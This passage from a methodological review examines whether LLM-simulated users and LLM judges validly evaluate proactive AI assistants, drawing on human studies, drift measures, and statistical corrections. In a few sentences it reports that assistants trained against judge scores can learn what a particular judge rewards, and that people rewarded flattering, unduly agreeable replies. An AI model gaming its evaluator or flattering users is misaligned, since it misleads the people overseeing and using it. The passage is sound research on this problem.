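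Modgil's labels show how much the choice can matter. The table applies each method to three simple policies, giving the share of decisions that count as correct. (Modgil did not score any detector against the majority, because the actions that two annotators shared came to light only after the detectors had run.)

| Policy | Majority label | Spread of views | Disputed actions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
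| Never interrupt | 89% | 83% | 100% |
| Interrupt at the 6 actions that two annotators flagged | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Interrupt at the 23 actions that anyone flagged | 70% | 76% | 100% |

The second policy scores 11 points higher than never interrupting when judged against the majority label, but less than four points higher when judged against the spread of views. Leaving out the disputed actions removes every intervention from the test, so all three policies get a perfect score.

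Modelling the spread of judgments requires more annotators per item. With three annotators, $p_i$ can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and if the true share is 60%, the estimate has a standard error of 28 percentage points. With 30 annotators, the standard error is still 9 points. Lu and colleagues collected three votes on each ProactiveBench item, so they could at least report scores separately for unanimous and split items.

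The share of people who want an offer also doesn't show whether people differ from each other or each person's answer varies. If 60% of people always want the offer and 40% never do, an agent that learns its user's preference could please everyone. If each person wants it 60% of the time, depending on mood, learning their usual preference won't help, and the agent has to judge their current mood or ask. Both cases give $p_i = 0.6$, and telling them apart requires repeated answers from the same people.

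## Checking simulated results against people and correcting them

Developers use simulated users mainly to improve agents, so the most demanding test of a simulation is whether an agent that does better with simulated users also does better with people. Two studies come close to running this test, one with writing assistants and one with a proactive assistant.

### Training with simulated users, testing with people

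In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train several copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, as conversational assistants. Two judge models scored each practice conversation, and the training strengthened behaviour that earned high scores. The copies differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One practised with a larger model instructed to play a human user with a particular goal. Another practised with the same larger model after the researchers had fine-tuned it on real users' messages from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Huang also used.

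The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant worked with two of three assistants: the untrained original and these two trained copies. For at least five turns, the participant saw the two assistants' unlabelled replies side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from there. The table compares these choices with the judges' scores, out of 100, for conversations with simulated users. Each lead is the first assistant's score minus the second's.

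| Assistants compared | Lead with the role-playing user | Lead with the fine-tuned user | People's choices for the first (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user, against the original | 20.0 | 12.0 | 50.6% (46.5–54.9) |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the original | 20.2 | 21.6 | 58.1% (54.3–61.8) |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with the role-playing user | 0.2 | 9.6 | 57.3% (53.4–61.1) |

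With the role-playing user, both trained assistants scored about 20 points above the original and almost the same as each other, but people preferred only one of them to the original. A benchmark built on that simulated user would have shown a large improvement in the other assistant, which people didn't notice, and would not have shown the difference they noticed between the two. This matters for proactivity because the simulated users in PARE and ProPerSim are also models instructed to play a role.

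The fine-tuned user gave more accurate results, but it still put the first assistant 12 points ahead of the original even though people had no clear preference. Suh and colleagues blame unrealistic behaviour by the role-playing user. The judges may also have contributed, since the same two models apparently supplied both the training scores and these test scores, and an assistant can learn what a particular judge rewards.

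Making the role-playing user more realistic helped somewhat. Assistants did better on WildBench, a set of tasks from real conversations, when the simulated user they trained with started from real opening messages or had a personality trait such as impatience. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user still beat the best of them in 58.5% of comparisons. Using a larger model to play the user brought no significant gain. Participants didn't try these other assistants, so the evidence for them comes only from language models' grades.

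All participants had asked for help with their writing, so the study provides no direct evidence about unprompted offers, where the agent must also learn when to stay silent.

In their study with 1,000 personas, Xuan and colleagues trained a proactive assistant. GPT-4.1 played each persona through a simulated week and reacted to an assistant's offers. This produced about 100,000 training examples for a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. In tests with simulated users, the untrained model's decision to speak or stay silent matched the user's wishes 14% of the time. Training raised this to 82%, and adapting the assistant to each simulated user raised it to 88%.

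The evidence from people is more modest. Thirty-four participants each compared ten pairs of responses to everyday situations shown in storyboards, and chose the personalised assistant's response 62% of the time. The standard error would be 2.6 percentage points if the 340 choices were independent, but the true uncertainty is larger because each person made ten choices and the same storyboards recurred. The researchers call the result descriptive. Because the responses were tailored to invented personas, the result shows that people noticed and often liked the difference, but not that the assistant had learned what these participants wanted.

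The same participants then rated ten more storyboard interactions. One group had an assistant that adapted to their feedback, one had an assistant that did not, and one had a mixture. The adaptive assistant received higher average ratings than the unchanging one for trust, comfort and satisfaction, but this is weak evidence because each group had only about 11 people. Participants rated the timing only after the assistant had acted, so the largest gain in the simulation, knowing when to stay silent, was not tested with people.

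That gain also depended on the simulated user. The same trained assistant made the right timing decision at 88% of moments with GPT-4.1 as the user, 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4.1 had also generated the training data. Like the writing assistant trained with a role-playing user, this assistant may have partly learned how one model behaves. Testing an agent with simulated users it didn't train with is an inexpensive way to check for this before recruiting human participants.

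### Why matching averages is not enough

A developer who can't afford such a study may instead match the simulated acceptance rate to people's. A little algebra shows where this can still go wrong. Suppose people accept shares $h_A$ and $h_B$ of the offers from agents A and B, and the simulation's errors are $b_A$ and $b_B$. The simulated effect of replacing A with B is then

$$(h_B + b_B) - (h_A + b_A) = (h_B - h_A) + (b_B - b_A)$$

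If simulated responses to agent A match people's responses, the error for that agent, $b_A$, is zero. The error for agent B, $b_B$, is still unknown, and the estimated effect is off by that amount. The estimate is correct only if the error is the same for both agents, which can't be checked by testing only one of them.

In Li and Ji's climate experiments, the prompt that best matched individual answers raised one model's average error in estimating effects on behaviour from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. Another prompt, which asked the models to reason from a person's values and beliefs to their actions, gave the most accurate estimates of effects overall for all three models. A developer who chose prompts only by their fit to individual answers would not have picked it. Across countries, accuracy in predicting answers was almost unrelated to accuracy in estimating effects, with a rank correlation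 of 0.10.

One problem was that the models tied behaviour too closely to attitudes. Among people, the correlation between belief in climate change and taking action was only 0.11, but in one model's answers it was 0.39 with the basic prompt. Many people like the idea of timely help but ignore most offers, so a simulated user that always acted on its stated attitude would accept too many offers from a proactive agent. Li and Ji used small, older models in surveys, so how large the error would be with current models and real offers is unknown.

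### Simulated users that change with the agent

The error can differ between agents because the simulated user may, in effect, become a different person when the agent changes. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man talking to a health coach. The model may write as a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, but as someone less active if the coach keeps to generalities. If the less active man reports more satisfaction, that may be because his coach is better or because he is easier to please.

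In an experiment with people, everyone's background is settled before the experiment starts, and random assignment makes the groups comparable. A language model has only a short description and fills in the rest from whatever it reads, including the agent's messages. If $L$ is the description, $X$ the user's full set of characteristics and $A$ the agent, drift means that

$$P(X \mid A=1, L) \neq P(X \mid A=0, L)$$

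Lin and colleagues detect drift by asking the simulated user about something that the agent could not have changed, such as citizenship or race. They compare the answers under the two agents with the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \big|P(z \mid A=1, L) - P(z \mid A=0, L)\big|$$

Suppose 60% of simulated users call themselves experienced programmers after working with a cautious agent, and 40% do after working with an eager one. The distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2, or 0.2. Even without drift, chance produces an average distance of about 0.10 when each agent has 30 conversations and the question splits users evenly.

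Lin and colleagues tested two versions of an assistant that discussed books and films, one told to be positive about a title and the other negative. Most of the models that played the user gave different answers depending on the version, even to questions whose answers were supposed to stay fixed. Adding detail to the user's description often reduced this drift, especially when the detail was relevant to the task. In a related experiment with survey questions, adding general facts such as income and education sometimes made the drift worse at first. As the descriptions grew, the estimated effect of the assistant's attitude shifted and then settled. The study had no human results for comparison, so a settled estimate could still be wrong.

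Tests of proactive agents may be especially prone to this drift. An agent that keeps offering to rewrite a paragraph could lead the user model to write as someone who struggles with writing, and such a person would accept more help. PARE's user model has a goal but almost no biography, which leaves much of the persona for the model to fill in. Nobody seems to have measured drift in such a test, but doing so would take only one extra question at the end of each run.

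### People and their simulated twins

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for simulated effects. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chat models two years earlier. Each participant talked to four versions of Llama side by side, on up to four topics, and ranked them. GPT-4o then simulated a twin of each participant from their demographic details and their own account of their values. The twins separately talked to the same four models and ranked them too.

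The twins ranked the four models in the same order as people did, and the estimated strength of each model was nearly the same in both groups (a correlation of 0.98). With only four models, that agreement could partly be luck. People and twins also rewarded mostly the same qualities, which is more convincing evidence. Among people, a one-unit rise in a reply's score for specificity raised the odds of ranking the model first by 33%, and a one-unit rise in flattery and undue agreement raised them by 18%. The twins' figures did not differ significantly from these. The exception was replies that sought a personal relationship, which raised the odds by 12% for people and lowered them by about 4% for the twins.

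These results seem to conflict with Li and Ji's, but Kirk and colleagues gave their simulated users an easier task. When a simulated user ranks four models side by side, a general tendency to approve raises all four equally and doesn't change their order. The same simulated user also judges all four, which leaves less room for drift. A simulated user that accepts or refuses one offer from one agent has neither advantage.

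The twins also agreed with people only on average. A twin picked the same favourite model as its human counterpart in 32.3% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings, given minutes apart, agreed on the favourite in 68.8% of cases. The twins ranked the model listed first as the best 44.9% of the time, and the model listed last 7.2% of the time. The researchers randomised the order, which stops this bias from favouring any one model, but each individual ranking remains unreliable.

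Effects that developed over several turns could even reverse with twins. When people became more flattering, the model's next reply tended to be more flattering too, but when twins did, it tended to be less flattering. Huang's comparison of pushback also found a failure within the conversation, where GPT-6 Luna's stance gap was zero but people's was not.

For proactivity, this gives some support for using simulated users to compare clearly different agents, provided each simulated user judges several agents together. It does little to support simulating how a particular person will respond, which an agent needs in order to learn when that person wants help.

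### Matches that a guess of "no effect" would also achieve

Comparing effects is better than comparing averages, but a match can still be weak evidence that the simulation is valid. Researchers often use an equivalence test, which the simulation passes if the 90% interval for the difference between the simulated and human effects lies within a margin chosen in advance. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) points out that a simulation that always returns zero will pass whenever the human effect is small and precisely measured.

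Suppose that waiting until a user has read an email raises acceptance among people by an estimated 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 3. The 90% interval runs from about −2 to 8. This is within a margin of 10 points, so a simulated user whose acceptance rate doesn't depend on timing would pass the test.

Shao and colleagues reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from American survey experiments, using a margin of 0.20 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed in 58 comparisons, while a constant guess of zero would have passed in 72, including 42 of the 58 that GPT-4 passed.

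GPT-4 still did better than chance. It passed 16 comparisons that a prediction of zero effect failed, when chance would have produced about 1.6. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.81 with the real ones, so the pattern was roughly right, but their sizes were wrong. Multiplying its predictions by a factor learned from the other experiments removed much of the error and raised the number of passes to 76.

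Similar adjustments could correct simulated effects for proactive agents if there were enough human experiments to learn them from. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) tested a more general calibration method on artificial data. The raw simulated effect averaged 0.75 when the true effect was 0.30, and calibration recovered the true value almost exactly. But these data were designed to satisfy the method's assumptions, and no one has shown that data from simulated users of proactive agents satisfy them.

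### Correcting for a judge's errors

If researchers know how often an LLM judge makes errors, they can correct an agent's average score for those errors with the simple Rogan-Gladen formula. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Let $\theta$ be the share of an agent's decisions that people would approve. The judge's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of those decisions that it also approves. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of decisions people would reject that it also rejects. The judge's observed approval rate $q$ combines correct and mistaken approvals:

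$$q = \theta\,Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected rate:

$$\theta = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

ProactiveBench's reward model had a sensitivity of 0.933 and a specificity of 0.90. If it approves 70% of an agent's decisions, the corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.933 + 0.90 − 1), or 72%. The correction is small because false approvals and false rejections nearly cancel at this rate. If it approved 30%, the corrected rate would be 24%.

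GPT-4o approved nearly everything in the same test, so its sensitivity was 1 and its specificity about 0.017. In practice, the correction can recover nothing from this judge's verdicts, because the denominator is only about 0.017 and any error in the observed rate grows about sixtyfold. An observed approval rate of 99.0% would imply that people approve 40% of the decisions, and a rate of 99.5% would imply 70%. An observed rate of 70% would give an impossible −1,700%.

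Even with a good judge, the correction adds uncertainty, because researchers have to estimate the judge's error rates too. Lu and colleagues' test had 60 decisions that people approved and 60 that they rejected. For an agent's score on 233 events, the size of ProactiveBench's test, the correction raises the standard error from 3.0 points to about 4.7, which is larger than the two-point correction itself.

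The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every agent. The reward model's error rate varies by agent because it was wrong only about silences. For an agent that always makes an offer, the reward model's test results suggest no correction, so 70% stays 70%. For an agent that always stays silent, the sensitivity is 26/30 and the specificity 24/30, so 70% becomes 75%. A single pair of error rates would give both agents 72%. Researchers should therefore estimate error rates separately for offers and silences, and apply each pair to the matching decisions.

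Even then, the result is only the rate at which the labellers, who were onlookers, would have approved.

### Combining many simulated answers with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference needs no fixed error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for studies that have many predictions from a model and few real measurements. Researchers measure the model's average error on the cases where they have both, and subtract it from the model's average on the rest. For an acceptance rate, this gives

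$$\hat\theta = \bar f_N - (\bar f_n - \bar y_n)$$

Here $\bar f_N$ is the simulated acceptance rate on a large set of $N$ offers. $\bar f_n$ and $\bar y_n$ are the simulated and human acceptance rates on a smaller random set of $n$ offers from the same source.

In an invented example, a simulated user accepts 80% of 2,000 offers. People and the simulated user then both answer another 100 offers, of which people accept 55%. The simulated user accepts 30 offers that people do not, and people accept 5 that the simulated user does not, so the simulated user's acceptance rate is 25 percentage points too high. Subtracting 25 points from the original 80% gives an estimate that people would accept 55% of the 2,000 offers.

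The method has removed the bias, but the result is no more precise than before. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(f-y)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16}{2000} + \frac{0.2875}{100}} \approx 0.054$$

That is 5.4 points. The 100 human answers alone also give 55%, but with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45/100}$, or 5.0 points, so the researchers would have done better to ignore all 2,000 simulated answers.

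This happens because the simulated user predicts individual answers poorly. The calculation replaces the variance of people's answers (0.2475) with the variance of the gap between simulated and human answers (0.2875). The gap varies more because the two disagree in both directions, whereas a constant bias would add nothing to the variance. If the only disagreements had been 25 offers that the simulated user alone accepted, the bias would still be 25 points, but the standard error would be 4.4 points.

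Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by adjusting how much the predictions count. For an average, the weighted estimate is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_n + \lambda(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

A weight $\lambda$ of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human answers. The best weight depends on how closely the simulated and human answers vary together:

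$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(f,y)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)}$$

In the example, the simulated user and the person accept the same 50 of the 100 offers. If their answers were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 100 × 0.80 × 0.55, or 44 offers. The covariance is therefore 0.06 and the best weight is about 0.36, which reduces the standard error to 4.8 points. The gain is approximate because researchers estimate the weight from the same small sample, but a simulated user whose answers are unrelated to people's gets a weight near zero and adds little error.

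The 2,000 simulated answers also improve precision very little, about as much as nine or ten more human answers would. The correlation between simulated and human answers is only 0.30 here, and it would have to reach about 0.72 to halve the number of people needed. Current simulated users may fall well short of that, since Kirk and colleagues' twins rarely picked their counterpart's favourite model.

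*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), by a separate group, confirmed that the original method's intervals cover the true value as often as they should. But the intervals' validity depends on how researchers choose the human sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method assume a sampling scheme that doesn't depend on earlier answers. If researchers showed people only the most interesting offers, or kept adding offers for whichever agent was in the lead, they would need one of the newer extensions. Changing the agent also changes the offers, so researchers need to collect human answers for each agent.

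### A validation study for a proactivity benchmark

A benchmark such as PARE could include a human study designed for these comparisons. It would start with a random sample of the benchmark's scenarios and at least five agents. Two of the agents should be versions of the same agent that differ only in when they make offers. Two random rankings of five agents match exactly one time in 120, so a match would be stronger evidence than it is with four agents.

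People and simulated users should receive the same offers after the same events. The simplest way to do this is to record each agent's offers and replay them to both groups. Offers prompted by incoming events, such as an email that sets a budget, suit replay best because they don't depend on what the user has done so far. Participants should be doing work that matters to them, such as answering emails for a payment that rises with the number they finish, so that an interruption sets them back. A smaller set of live sessions could cover what happens after an offer, which a replay can't show.

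For each offer, the researchers would record whether the participant accepted it, refused it, opened it without deciding, or ignored it. Asking participants at the end of the session could separate the offers they saw and ignored from those they missed. The simulated users need the same time limit and the same options, including carrying on with their work. At least three different models should play the user, and the researchers should fix the prompts before they see the human results. Each model should also answer a question about a fixed characteristic, to reveal drift.

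Shao and colleagues' formula gives a minimum for the number of people. With a margin of $\delta$ standard deviations, no simulation can pass an equivalence test unless each version of the agent has more than about

$$2\left(\frac{1.645}{\delta}\right)^2$$

participants. When about half of all offers succeed, a margin of 10 percentage points is 0.20 standard deviations and requires 136 people per version, while a margin of 5 points requires about 540. These are bare minimums. To give a perfect simulation an 80% chance of passing with the 10-point margin, the study would need about 430 people per version if each answered one offer. Two versions would then take roughly twice as many participants as Zhou and colleagues recruited. Letting each person respond to several agents in different scenarios would reduce the number, as long as the analysis allows for the similarity between one person's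 answers.

The results on level should report, for each agent, the shares of offers that people and each simulated user accepted, refused and ignored. If a benchmark also uses an LLM judge, participants should say afterwards whether they wanted each offer, and whether they wanted help at moments when the agent stayed silent. Comparing the judge's decisions with these answers would give its error rates for both offers and silences.

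To report the effect, researchers should compare the two versions of the same agent. They should publish the change in acceptance among people, the change with each simulated user, and an interval for the difference between each simulated change and the human one. They should also state whether a prediction of no change would have passed the test. If it would, passing is no evidence that the simulated user responds to timing at all.

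The separate report on rankings should count only pairs of agents where people clearly rank one above the other, since the other pairs have no reliable human order. PARE's ranking of agents by acceptance was nearly the same with three user models, and this study would show whether people rank them the same way.

Anyone who uses human results to improve a simulated user should set aside half of those results for the final test, which should also include at least one change to the agent not used in tuning. Otherwise, the simulated user may match the human results for changes its developers have already seen but not for new ones.
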